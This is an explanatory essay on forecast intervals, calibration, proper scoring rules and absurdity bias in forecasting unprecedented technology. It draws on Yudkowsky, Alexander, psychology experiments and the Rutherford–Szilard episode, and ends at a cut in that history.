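# Absurdity bias and wide intervals in forecasts of unprecedented technology

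## What a forecast interval is and how it is judged

Absurdity bias is the error of judging a claim improbable because it sounds strange, when strangeness is poor evidence or better evidence should override it. Overprecision is a separate error, that of being too certain about one's own estimates. Both matter most for technologies without precedent, because forecasters have little to check their first impressions against. They may dismiss an outcome that later happens, or give a range of dates so narrow that the true date falls outside it. The usual advice is to give wider ranges and leave some probability for outcomes that nobody has listed. But a range can also be too wide to be useful, so this advice needs a standard, and statisticians and weather forecasters have worked out most of one.

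### A date, a distribution and an interval

No fusion power plant with an output of 100 megawatts exists yet. Metaculus, a website that pools probability forecasts, hosts the public question *When will the first 100 Megawatt fusion-based electrical generation facility come into service?* (2016). By July 2025, 251 forecasters had answered it. The median of their combined forecast was November 2041, meaning even odds of arrival before or after that month. The forecast gave a 25% chance of arrival before May 2034 and a 25% chance after September 2055.

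Suppose a forecaster agrees with those figures and also gives a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2080 (both invented for this example). If someone asks her for a single date, she answers 2041. Her full belief is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every stretch of time, including the stretch after 2080, and to the possibility that nobody ever builds the plant. The dates at which the running total reaches 10%, 25% and so on are the percentiles of the distribution. Her 80% forecast interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, or 2030 to 2080, leaving 10% of her probability on each side. Her 50% interval runs from 2034 to 2055.

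The interval gives information that the single date doesn't. Hers stretches 11 years below the median and 39 years above it, so she thinks a long delay is much more plausible than the technology arriving early by the same amount. Another forecaster could also answer 2041 but have an 80% interval of 2038 to 2045, a disagreement that the dates alone would hide. Her interval still doesn't show how she divides the last 10% among 2081, the next century and never.

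### How it differs from a textbook confidence interval

People often call such a range a confidence interval, but that term means something different in statistics. Jerzy Neyman, who formalized confidence intervals in the 1930s, defined them by the procedure that produces them. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that, when applied to many fresh samples, produces intervals that contain the true value 95% of the time. Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015) point out in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* that Neyman denied that this 95% is the probability that one particular interval, once computed, contains the true value.

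Morey and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from the older literature. A 10-metre submersible is lost, with its rescue hatch exactly halfway along the hull. Two bubbles float up, each from a random point along its length. Each bubble is equally likely to come from either side of the hatch, so the two bubbles straddle it half the time. If the rescuers always report the stretch between the bubbles as their interval for the hatch, they have a valid 50% confidence procedure. But when the bubbles surface 9 metres apart, the interval is certain to contain the hatch, because no bubble can rise more than 5 metres from it. When they surface a centimetre apart, the hatch could be anywhere in a stretch of almost 10 metres, yet the 50% interval is only one centimetre wide.

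A forecast interval expresses one person's degree of belief about one quantity, given everything that person knows, and is not based on repeated samples. It most closely resembles the Bayesian credible interval, which attaches a probability to the particular range. According to *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, this requires an extra assumption about how probable the different values were before the data were seen, called a prior distribution. A forecast about fusion depends heavily on the prior because data on the question itself are scarce.

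Trained people often confuse the two kinds of interval. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, found about a dozen studies of how students, researchers and clinicians read confidence intervals, with more than 5,700 participants in total. A common mistake was to think that a 95% interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. In one study, only about 2% of 562 Dutch students and researchers recognised that all six statements on a questionnaire were false, although later researchers criticised the questionnaire. Reading the percentage as a probability is correct for a forecast interval. Someone who gives 2030 to 2080 as an 80% interval thinks there is an 80% probability that the plant will arrive between those dates.

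### Calibration, hit rate and sharpness

A good forecaster's 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten, so a single miss doesn't prove that she is a bad forecaster. A better check is her hit rate, the share of many such intervals that contain the true value, which should be near 90%. The more general property is calibration. Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, in *Verifying probabilistic forecasts*, define a forecasting method as calibrated if events that it declares to have probability *p* occur with relative frequency *p*. Moore and Healy report in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that people's 90% intervals contain the right answer less than half the time.

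Checking calibration requires a fair number of resolved questions. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives ten independent 90% intervals still has about a 7% chance that seven or fewer will contain the outcome. Forecasts of new technology resolve slowly, which leaves few to check, and their errors tend to be correlated. Several misses are therefore weaker evidence of poor calibration than the same number of independent misses would be.

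A finer test uses the whole forecast distribution. For each question, the evaluator records the percentile of the forecast at which the outcome landed. If the forecaster is calibrated, outcomes land in each tenth of the distribution equally often. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) explain in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* that too many outcomes in the middle indicate distributions that are too wide on average, and too many at both ends often mean that they are too narrow.

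A forecaster can be well calibrated, however, without providing any useful information. If she is asked for ten 90% intervals, she can answer "between zero and infinity" nine times and give an impossible range the tenth time, and her hit rate will be exactly 90%.

The simulation that Gneiting and colleagues ran also shows that intervals can have the right hit rate and still be wider than necessary. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a number representing the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a bell curve centred on that number. The "ideal" forecaster saw the first number and used it to forecast. The "climatological" forecaster ignored it and issued the same long-run distribution every time, like someone forecasting tomorrow's temperature from only the historical average and spread. Their 90% intervals had nearly the same hit rate, 90.0% for the ideal forecaster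 and 90.7% for the climatological one, but the climatological intervals were 4.65 units wide on average, against 3.29 for the ideal ones.

Forecasts are also judged on sharpness, which is how concentrated they are. Anyone can measure sharpness as soon as the forecasts are published, whereas measuring calibration also requires the outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because a sharp but badly calibrated forecast misleads people more than a vague one does.

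### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule combines the two qualities in one number. The rule should be proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by stating what she really believes. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) notes that most of the more recent literature treats them as penalties, so that lower scores are better.

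The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in 1952, and it has been widely used since. Expressed as a penalty, it is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 if the forecaster gave the outcome 50%, 2.30 if they gave it 10%, and 4.61 if they gave it 1%. If they gave it zero, the penalty is infinite, and later successes cannot offset it.

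To see that the rule is proper, suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance and announces a probability *q*. Her expected penalty is −0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*), which is smallest, at 0.61, when *q* is 0.7. It rises to 0.76 if she exaggerates to 90% and to 0.69 if she retreats to 50%. If she were instead rewarded with the probability she gave to the actual outcome, her expected reward would be 0.7*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*), which is largest when *q* is 1, so she would do best to claim certainty.

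Gneiting and Raftery found the same fault in real weather data. They used 16,015 records of forecast and observed air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, with forecasts from five runs of a weather model. The runs differed from one another by less than their errors, so the raw forecasts were too narrow. Gneiting and Raftery then looked for the factor by which to multiply the spread to get the best average score. Four proper rules gave factors between 1.62 and 2.41, with the log score giving the highest. The rule that scores a forecast by its density at the observed value gave 0.05, which would shrink an already narrow spread to a twentieth of its size.

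For a quantity such as a date or a temperature, the log score uses the density of the distribution at the outcome. In the two-forecaster simulation, the ideal forecaster averaged 1.41 and the climatological forecaster 1.75 (lower is better), a difference that was not visible in their hit rates. However, a single disastrous miss can dominate the average, and the score gives no credit for probability placed close to the outcome but not on it. It also requires a full distribution, and many forecasters supply only the two ends of a range.

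For those forecasters there is the interval score. Let *l* and *u* be the lower and upper ends of the interval, and let α be 1 minus the stated probability, so that α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. Then:

interval score = (*u* − *l*) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the interval)

*Comparing Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion with the Interval Score* (2022) describes the interval score's two terms as a penalty for width and a penalty for missing. Suppose two people give 90% intervals for a quantity that turns out to be 50. The first said 10 to 30. Her interval is 20 wide and misses by 20. The miss is multiplied by 2/α, which is 20 for a 90% interval, so she scores 20 + 20 × 20 = 420. The second said 5 to 60, which contains 50, so the score is just the interval's width, 55.

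If the outcome had been 25, the first forecaster would have scored 20 and the second still 55, so a narrow interval does score better when it contains the outcome. If the first forecaster's intervals always have this width and always miss by 20 when they miss, her average score over many questions will be better than the second forecaster's 55 as long as she misses less than 8.75% of the time.

The factor 2/α ensures that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes. Suppose she moves the upper end of a 90% interval outward by one small unit. This adds one unit to the penalty for width, but takes 20 units off the penalty for a miss if the outcome lies above the interval. The move improves her expected score as long as she thinks the chance of such an outcome is greater than 5%, so she should stop when it reaches 5%. The same reasoning holds at the lower end, so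 her best interval runs from her 5th percentile to her 95th. For an 80% interval, the factor is 10 and the best endpoints are her 10th and 90th percentiles, as in the fusion example.

The interval score can reveal poor intervals that look good on both hit rate and average width. Gneiting and Raftery simulated a process that is much harder to predict at some moments than at others, and compared ways of producing 95% intervals for it. One method's intervals contained 94.98% of outcomes and had an average width of 3.79. Intervals from the true distribution contained 95.01% and had an average width of 4.00. The first method still had a worse interval score (10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better) because its intervals shrank to a point when the outcome was most uncertain. Similarly, a person who gives sensible ranges on familiar questions could have a respectable overall record even if their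 ranges on unfamiliar questions are far too narrow.

Forecasts of new technology often produce infinitely wide intervals. If a forecaster thinks there is more than a 10% chance that nobody will ever build the plant, the upper end of her 80% interval is "never". *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024) leaves infinite intervals out of the average score and reports separately how common they are. This keeps the average finite, but the average then excludes the questions on which the forecaster was least sure.

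### Saying "I don't know" formally, and what "unprecedented" means

A forecaster who wants to claim as little as possible can formally do so by choosing the distribution with maximum entropy, which is the most spread-out one consistent with what she knows. Entropy is Shannon's measure of uncertainty, the sum of each probability times its logarithm, with the sign reversed. It equals the penalty she expects under the log score if her probabilities are right.

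Suppose a forecaster divides the possible dates for the fusion plant into four classes: before 2035, from 2035 to 2049, from 2050 to 2099, and later or never. If she knows nothing beyond this list, maximum entropy gives each class 25%, and her logarithmic penalty is 1.39 whatever happens. Someone who puts 70% on one class and 10% on each of the others gets a penalty of 0.36 if the favoured class is correct and 2.30 if it is not. If the first forecaster has good reason to put the earliest class at 10%, she keeps that figure and gives the other three 30% each. The probabilities depend on how she drew up the list, because splitting one class in two changes all of them.

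A forecaster who has a record of past outcomes can usually base her forecast on it. For example, Gneiting and Raftery describe forecasting Seattle's highest temperature on Independence Day by smoothing the record of past temperatures on that date. Such forecasts are calibrated by construction, though often not very sharp, and meteorologists use them as a baseline for judging more ambitious forecasts.

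In forecasting, an unprecedented event is one with no close past cases from which to take a frequency. For the first 100-megawatt fusion plant, there is no list of earlier first plants whose dates would show how wide an interval should be. A forecaster therefore can't achieve calibration simply by using past frequencies, as a climatological forecaster does, and must judge how vague to make even a deliberately vague forecast. There are still partly similar cases, such as the first fission plants and other very large engineering projects, but somebody has to decide which of them are close enough to count, and the resulting frequency depends on that choice.

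## How a sense of absurdity becomes a forecasting error

A forecaster who has no past frequencies to rely on can easily let her first impression of a claim, as sensible or ridiculous, determine the probability she gives it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI and errors of reasoning, described in 2007 how this goes wrong. Much of his account holds up, but his claim about the historical record is harder to defend. Psychologists have run experiments on closely related questions, but not on this exact one.

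### Judging probability by resemblance

People often judge how probable something is by how closely it resembles a typical case, which psychologists call the representativeness heuristic. Yudkowsky (2006), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman offered 125 students a bet on a die with four green faces and two red ones. Each student picked a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared in 20 rolls. The options were red-green-red-red-red, the same sequence with a green in front, and a green followed by five reds. About 65% picked the second, although the first is a better bet because it appears whenever the second does. The second has the largest share of greens, so it looks most like what a mostly green die would produce.

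Yudkowsky suggested that the absurdity heuristic is the mirror image of the representativeness heuristic. The less an outcome resembles what a process usually produces, the less probable people think it is. His examples include an egg unscrambling itself, water flowing upward and machines thinking. Physics all but rules out the first two, whereas thinking machines were merely unfamiliar. Someone who judges only by how strange an outcome feels can't tell these cases apart.

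Yudkowsky also suspected that people react more strongly to something strange when it would ruin a plan or might be part of a swindle. A man who says he saw a little blue man in the street is odd, but if he says the blue man will bring you a pot of gold in return for your wallet, you have reason to be angry. That would help explain why forecasts of technology, which often come with a request for money, meet such hostile disbelief, but he had no experiment to support the idea.

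### When the heuristic becomes a bias

The heuristic works most of the time. Nearly everything people let go of falls, so anyone who doubts a report of an object falling upward will usually be right. Yudkowsky named three circumstances in which the heuristic leads to errors, and the blogger Scott Alexander quotes them in full in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition* (2022).

One error occurs when a forecaster knows physical laws that settle the question but goes by appearances anyway. A litre of air at room temperature weighs about 1.2 grams and a litre of helium about 0.17, so each litre of helium can lift roughly a gram. A balloon rises if its skin weighs less than the total lift. Anyone who can do this calculation should expect the balloon to rise, however odd that looks, but people may not trust the result until they see it happen.

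The neglected evidence need not be as solid as a law of nature. Yudkowsky mentions studies that, as he reads them, find no net benefit from additional spending on medicine. Readers who reject those studies because everybody knows that medicine cures people are making the same mistake, even if the studies turn out to be flawed. One reader of his essay partly defended such people, arguing that a long abstract argument can hide an error, so those who know they are bad at abstract reasoning have some reason to prefer an impression they can check directly. Yudkowsky's rule is that better evidence should override the impression, but people may reasonably disagree about whether a long argument is better evidence.

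Finally, the impression of absurdity can mislead a forecaster who has no better evidence if the outward features of a process change over the period of the forecast. A person's sense of what is normal comes from the world she grew up in, and Yudkowsky thought that fifty years was long enough to make it a poor guide. Another reader complained that he had assumed an answer to the question of which features of the world stay stable and for how long. People still live in houses, marry and eat bread, so anyone who laughed a century ago at predictions that these habits would end was right.

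Yudkowsky's historical example is Lee de Forest, an American radio inventor who was charged with fraud in 1913 for selling shares in the Radio Telephone Company. His accusers cited his claim that radio would carry the human voice across the Atlantic within a few years, which they called absurd and deliberately misleading. Two years later, engineers sent speech by radio from Virginia to Paris. Yudkowsky offers this as a case of ignoring known laws, but it fits only loosely, because nothing in the accusation suggests that anyone had done a calculation and disregarded it.

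Physical laws still limit what can happen. Many events of the 20th century would have seemed absurd to people in the 19th, but as far as Yudkowsky could tell, none of them broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists knew by 1850. A reader pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the law as physicists stated it in the 1850s. The law still holds because physicists now count mass as a form of energy. A physicist in 1890 who used the law to rule out a metal that gives off heat for centuries without burning would have been wrong about radium. A well-tested law deserves far more trust than an impression, but a forecaster should still assign a little probability to scientists having misstated it.

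Yudkowsky suggested some reasons why past surprises don't weaken the habit as they should. People see history as a series of steps from strange conditions, such as nearly everyone being a peasant farmer, to normal ones, so they expect the future to be less strange than the present. Once they know what happened, they also underestimate how much it would have surprised them. Yudkowsky described an experiment, modelled on a real lawsuit, in which Kamin and Rachlinski asked people whether a city should have taken precautions against a flood. Of those who knew only what the city had known at the time, 76% thought precautions unnecessary. Of those who also learned that a flood had happened, 57% judged the city negligent. Explicitly telling people to avoid hindsight made almost no difference (56%).

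### Is it worse than saying "I don't know"?

Yudkowsky claimed that over the last few centuries the absurdity heuristic "has done worse than maximum entropy", meaning that people would have made better forecasts by admitting complete ignorance.

We can use the log score to calculate how often absurd-sounding claims must come true for a forecaster who dismisses them to do worse than maximum entropy. For a yes-or-no claim, maximum entropy means saying 50%, which gives a penalty of 0.69 whether or not the claim is true. If a forecaster gives 1% to every claim that sounds absurd to her, her penalty is 0.01 when the claim is false and 4.61 when it is true. Her average penalty is worse than 0.69 only if more than about 15% of those claims come true. The break-even rate is about 10% if she gives them one chance in a thousand, and about 5% at one in a million. If she gives them no chance, a single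 true claim makes her average penalty infinite. Yudkowsky is therefore right about people who say "impossible" and mean it. For people who mean "very unlikely", his claim holds only if a substantial share of absurd-sounding claims come true, and he did not count how many do.

The choice of outcomes also affects the probabilities, as it did in the fusion example. If a forecaster divides the possible states of transport in 2100 into a hundred kinds, maximum entropy gives each kind 1%, which is about the probability many people have in mind when they call an outcome absurd.

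Readers objected at once that the surprises everybody remembers, such as those that embarrassed Rutherford and the critics of the Wright brothers, are a selected sample, since they are the absurd claims that came true. Nobody has kept an equally good list of the absurd claims that failed. One reader recalled seeing predictions made in 1900 for the 20th century, perhaps half of which had turned out right or nearly right, and guessed that the absurdity heuristic does a fair bit better than maximum entropy. But the reader was relying on memory, and many of those predictions may have sounded sensible in 1900.

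The same reader later distinguished two meanings of "absurd" that the argument had conflated. The word can describe how a claim sounds when people first hear it, or it can mean that the claim has almost no chance of being true. The reader thought that sounding absurd is some evidence against a claim, but that it can never by itself justify giving a claim about the distant future almost no chance of being true.

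The dispute is therefore about a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often false claims sound absurd than true ones do. Suppose, using invented figures, that a fifth of the claims in some collection are true, and that 60% of the false claims and 20% of the true ones sound absurd. The odds against any one claim start at 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds against a claim that sounds absurd are 12 to 1, which means it has about an 8% chance of being true. If the ratio were 1, how a claim sounds would carry no information and the probability would stay at 20%. A forecaster needs a ratio of about 25 to justify a probability of 1%, and about 250 to justify one in a thousand.

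Ratios that high are possible only if true claims very rarely sound absurd. If half of all true claims sounded absurd, the ratio couldn't exceed 2, even if every false claim did too. The famous surprises show that true claims have sounded absurd, sometimes to experts. They probably exaggerate how often, since people remember a vindicated outcast better than an inventor whom everyone believed, and they aren't evidence of how often false claims sound absurd. They are a good reason to distrust a probability of one in a thousand that rests only on an impression, but not to ignore the impression altogether. The ratio must also vary a great deal between fields. It is surely enormous for an engineer judging a perpetual-motion machine, and it could be close to 1 for anybody imagining daily life in 2126.

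### What a mistaken dismissal costs

Nobody knows how often absurd-sounding claims come true, so it helps to compare the penalties for guessing too low and too high. Suppose 10% of the claims that sound absurd to a forecaster come true. If she says 10% each time, her average penalty under the log score is 0.3251 nats (the unit when the score uses natural logarithms). If she says 1%, it is 0.4696, which is 0.1445 higher. Now suppose only 1% of the claims come true. Her average penalty is 0.0560 if she says 1% and 0.1273 if she says 10%, a difference of 0.0713. Her estimate is off by a factor of ten in both cases, but being overconfident that the claims are false adds about twice as much to her penalty as being too cautious.

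Suppose a forecaster gives each of ten claims a 1% chance of being true when she should have said 10%, and one of them is true. She has cut the probability she gave the true claim by a factor of ten. In return, she gives each of the nine false claims a 99% chance of being false instead of 90%, which improves her forecast by a factor of only 1.1 per claim, or about 2.4 when multiplied over all nine.

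Under the log score, a forecaster who had to choose between saying 1% and saying 10% should choose 1% only if she believed that fewer than about 4% of claims that seem absurd to her come true. But she can also give a number in between. If she thinks the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, the average, 5.5%, has the best expected score. So when she is unsure how reliable her sense of absurdity is, the higher estimate should influence her answer most.

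### Where the reasons stop

Even a forecaster who accepts all this needs to know when to stop investigating a claim that sounds ridiculous. Alexander took up this problem after he mocked Neom, a Saudi development that was to include a skyscraper as tall as One World Trade Center and as long as Ireland. His main argument was that the idea was absurd. A reader objected, and Alexander admitted that he believed things many people find absurd, including the multiverse and the risk from AI.

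His defence was that every argument ends in an appeal to absurdity. If he calculated that the building would cost ten times its budget, he would be assuming that the Saudis can't build ten times more cheaply than everyone else. He could test that assumption against other Saudi projects, but only by assuming that the government isn't hiding some marvellous construction technology. Looking for evidence about that would require further assumptions. At some point he would have to dismiss a possibility simply because it seems ridiculous.

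Alexander thinks that when he writes for other people, he can stop arguing at the first point where they agree with him. Readers who already expect Neom to fail don't need a cost estimate. This rule doesn't work when people disagree. When Alexander was young, a friend recommended a book that claimed to prove extrasensory perception, and the rebuttals he found didn't help him because they only called the idea absurd. The rule also doesn't tell someone thinking alone where to stop. Alexander finds Yudkowsky's three circumstances inadequate for this, because they cover only the rare situations in which a person is given clear facts that contradict their impression.

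Alexander is right that nobody can check every premise, but some stopping points are much better than others. When he moves from "a building as long as Ireland is absurd" to "a secret technology that cuts construction costs by nine tenths is absurd", he is still relying on an impression, but claims of the second kind have probably been false far more reliably than claims about unusual buildings. Checking further premises is worthwhile as long as it raises the likelihood ratio.

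He offers four partial remedies as part of what he calls a mediocre answer. A forecaster can practise making predictions and keep score. If events she gives a 1% chance happen a third of the time, she is dismissing claims too soon. She can reconsider a claim when someone she trusts asks her to. She can occasionally investigate something she is completely sure of, in the hope that if many people do this, someone will catch the claims that were wrongly dismissed as absurd. She can also ask why a claim came to her attention at all.

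That last remedy is the most interesting of the four. If she wonders for no reason whether a random number between one and a million will be 282,058, she can forget about it, because nothing pointed to that number. Neom deserves some thought because the Saudi government says it is possible. To dismiss it, she has to explain why a government would spend $500 billion on an obviously bad idea. Alexander's explanation is that the king is a megalomaniac and people are afraid to object. He admits that this comes close to refuting a belief by attacking the motives of those who hold it, a method he dislikes and thinks always fails. Considering motives is still sensible here, because it helps her judge how likely people would be to make the claim if it were false. Flattering courtiers would be quite likely to make it, more so than independent engineers with nothing to gain.

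### Why always saying no looks like expertise

Earlier in 2022, before the Neom essay, Alexander wrote about people who follow a rule that is right 99.9% of the time but contribute nothing by following it. He joked that a rock with the verdict carved on it could do their jobs. One example is a security guard who ignores every noise because it has always been the wind. Another is a technology commentator who says that each new invention will change nothing.

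His most instructive example is a queen whose island has a volcano with a 1 in 1,000 chance of erupting each year. Some of her advisers honestly study the lava for faint signs, while others just say every year that the volcano won't erupt. An adviser in the second group has a 97% chance of getting through a 30-year career without a mistake. The honest advisers sometimes raise the alarm and are usually wrong. Suppose the lava looks odd in one year out of a hundred, and half of all eruptions come in those years. The chance of an eruption in an odd year is then 5%, so no eruption follows 19 out of 20 warnings, even if they are perfectly calibrated. The queen punishes false alarms and promotes the confident advisers, until nobody studies the lava. She may also become overconfident. If she starts out 99.9% sure that the volcano won't erupt that year and hears several experts agree, she might become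 99.999% sure, although they only applied a rule she already knew.

Zvi Mowshowitz, another blogger, disputes part of this in his reply, *Rock is Strong*. He argues that a commentator who always says no would not be the best forecaster if anyone kept proper score. Something strange eventually happens, and a person who gave it almost no probability loses everything she had gained. It is also unclear what "nothing ever changes" predicts in practice, since countries do sometimes collapse into dictatorship. Mowshowitz is equally doubtful about Alexander's professional sceptic, who attacks every idea that sounds ridiculous and has one known mistake. To be right 99.9% of the time, she would need to have written about a thousand columns, which would take ten years at two a week. He isn't sure she would be right even 90% of the time on subjects such as new treatments for Covid. A sceptic who rejects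 only perpetual-motion machines is always right, but for those who reject more, the rate depends on where they draw the boundary of "ridiculous" and how well they draw it.

However, proper scoring doesn't entirely solve the queen's problem. An adviser who says "0.1%" every year is calibrated, like the climatological forecaster in the weather simulation, and only advisers who study the lava and make sharper forecasts can outscore him. With the invented figures above, their advantage is less than 0.002 nats a year, far too small to detect in a lifetime. Mowshowitz still thinks the rule is useful, because a good forecaster might keep it on her desk as a warning against getting carried away.

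### What experiments on imagination show

Yudkowsky's essay followed the economist Robin Hanson's *What Evidence Ease of Imagination?* (2007), which asked whether people overestimate or underestimate the probability of scenarios that are easy to imagine. One reply pointed out that people who argue something won't happen because they can't imagine it are relying on a failed search, which is informative only if the search was thorough.

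Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, concluded from two experiments that an event seems more likely once it has become easier to picture. In one, before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the other, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they didn't predict a better win-loss record. Some students in each experiment also had to explain the outcome they had imagined, and this made no difference.

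Later experiments extended this to people's own lives. According to Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (2012), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, people who imagined winning a contest or being arrested came to think it more likely to happen to them, and homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were more likely to subscribe when they got the chance. Sherman and colleagues then found that imagining an illness can make it seem more likely if it is easy to imagine, but less likely if it is very hard to imagine.

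Difficulty in remembering seems to have a similar effect. In one experiment, people with no family history of heart disease had to recall three or eight of their own habits that either raised or lowered their risk. Among those asked for three, people who listed harmful habits felt more at risk than people who listed healthy ones. Among those asked for eight, the result reversed, presumably because people who struggled to think of eight harmful habits concluded that they couldn't have many.

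The most detailed measurements come from Szpunar and Schacter (2013), in *Get Real*. Thirty students listed people, places and objects they knew. A computer combined these at random, and the students imagined 90 encounters that might happen to them within five years, a third pleasant, a third unpleasant and a third neutral. The next day they imagined half of the encounters three more times, then imagined every encounter once and rated it. On a five-point plausibility scale, the unpleasant encounters scored 2.27 when imagined once that day and 2.77 when imagined four times. The pleasant ones went from 2.47 to 2.81. The neutral ones went only from 2.66 to 2.79, which could easily have been chance. Students whose plausibility ratings rose most also tended to report larger increases in ease (a correlation of 0.42), detail (0.38) and emotional arousal (0.59). Correlations across 30 people can't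 show which of the three, if any, caused the change.

Repetition therefore removed a discount that the students had at first applied to emotional events, but it isn't clear that this improved their judgment. Szpunar and Schacter asked half of the students about their next five years, and they expected 18% of their daily experiences to be negative and 44% to be neutral, so the initial discount may have been reasonable. Someone who thinks about a strange future every day for years could likewise come to find it plausible just because it is familiar.

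None of these experiments measures absurdity bias itself. The events were ordinary, such as elections, illnesses and meetings with friends, and the researchers mostly compared one group's judgments with another's. To show a bias, they would also need to know that the judgments were wrong. To test for the bias directly, researchers could collect a large set of forecasts and have people rate how strange each one sounded before anyone knew the outcome. They could then compare how often the strange ones came true with the probabilities people had given them. The results would also supply the likelihood ratio that the maximum entropy argument depends on.

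### Similar errors with other causes

Forecasters can underestimate change without finding it absurd. One cause is exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate how fast a compounding quantity grows. If a quantity starts at 1 and doubles every year, it grows by one unit in the first year. Someone who expects the same increase each year will predict 11 after ten years, when the right answer is 1,024. She can make this mistake without ever considering 1,024. If she calculates 1,024 correctly but rejects it because it seems impossibly large, her error is absurdity bias. Yudkowsky doubted that exponential growth bias explains much about forecasts of computing. A 20% increase in speed probably feels the same to people whether they start from a slow machine or a fast one. If so, projecting the same felt change forward would give roughly the right answer.

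Status quo bias is a preference for leaving things as they are. It affects what people want, so someone can have it while expecting enormous changes.

People also tend to treat the worst or largest event in living memory as a limit, a habit closely related to absurdity bias. Yudkowsky cites Robert Kates, who found in 1962 that people living on flood plains seemed unable to conceive of floods larger than those they had experienced. Yudkowsky suspects that people imagine the future the same way, picturing one change about as big as the biggest they remember, when the actual future will contain many changes at once.

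### Strange stories that seem too probable

People often find elaborate scenarios too easy to believe, so strangeness doesn't always lower judged probability. In the best-known demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had been active in protests as a student. When asked to rank several statements about her by probability, 89% of 88 undergraduates ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller". This is the conjunction fallacy. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the longer description can't be more probable.

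Professional forecasters make the same mistake. At a congress on forecasting, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland, and gave significantly higher figures. The invasion made the story more convincing by supplying a reason for the break, but adding it could only make the story less probable. Johnson and colleagues found something similar in 1993 among business students who were about to travel to Thailand. On average, the students would pay $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights, and $7.44 for the entire trip.

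So people can give a future technology too little probability when someone mentions it in a bare sentence, and too much when a novelist or a think tank surrounds it with names, dates and causes. But *The Unlikelihood Effect* (Karmarkar and Kupor, 2022) reports seven main experiments and six supplementary ones in which people who received more information about the causes of an outcome thought it less likely. A forecaster therefore can't simply adjust every strange-sounding estimate upward, because a vivid story may already have pushed it too high.

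A forecaster can check how she combines her estimates. People tend to overestimate the chance that several things will all happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. Seven independent events, each with a 90% chance, will all happen only 48% of the time. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed that futurists list a hundred absurd-seeming developments, bet against each one, and still predict that at least five will occur. If the developments are independent and each has a 5% chance, the chance of five or more is about 56%, and the chance of none is about 0.6%. Real technologies depend on one another, which makes it more likely that none will arrive, but a long enough list of separate possibilities still leaves little chance of a century without any. A forecaster who expects a future that looks normal to her can therefore be wrong even if she is right to bet against every item on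 the list.

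## What the record of failed technology forecasts shows

Nobody has counted how often strange-sounding claims about technology come true, so people who warn against dismissing them usually argue from a few famous mistakes. Ernest Rutherford called atomic power moonshine, Enrico Fermi thought a nuclear chain reaction was a remote possibility, and Wilbur Wright once told his brother that people wouldn't fly for fifty years. Each mistake looks less serious in context, and a few selected examples can't show how often experts are wrong. Researchers have also graded some whole collections of old forecasts, and many of the errors in them came from expecting too much.

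### Rutherford and Szilard

Accounts differ on what Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, said about atomic energy to the British Association for the Advancement of Science in Leicester on 11 September 1933. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986), a history of reactions to the discovery of fission, quotes him as saying that anyone who thought atomic energy usable "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge" was talking moonshine. The report in *The Times*, as reproduced by Today in Science History, lacks that qualification. The qualified remark was a correct description of physics in 1933, but without the qualification it sounds like a bad forecast. Rutherford does seem to have held the stronger view, since his biographer A. S. Eve recorded him as saying that scientists were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough for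 it to have commercial value.

Rutherford's pessimism was justified for the method John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had used in his laboratory the year before, when they split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each collision released a great deal of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. But James Chadwick, also in Rutherford's laboratory, had just identified the neutron, which can reach a nucleus without being repelled because it has no electric charge.

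Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read about the speech in a London newspaper. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that he was crossing Southampton Row when he saw how neutrons might overcome the problem. If the atoms of some element gave off two neutrons whenever they absorbed one, one splitting atom would split two more, those two would split four, and so on. If no neutrons were lost, about 10²⁴ atoms would be splitting after 80 doublings, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

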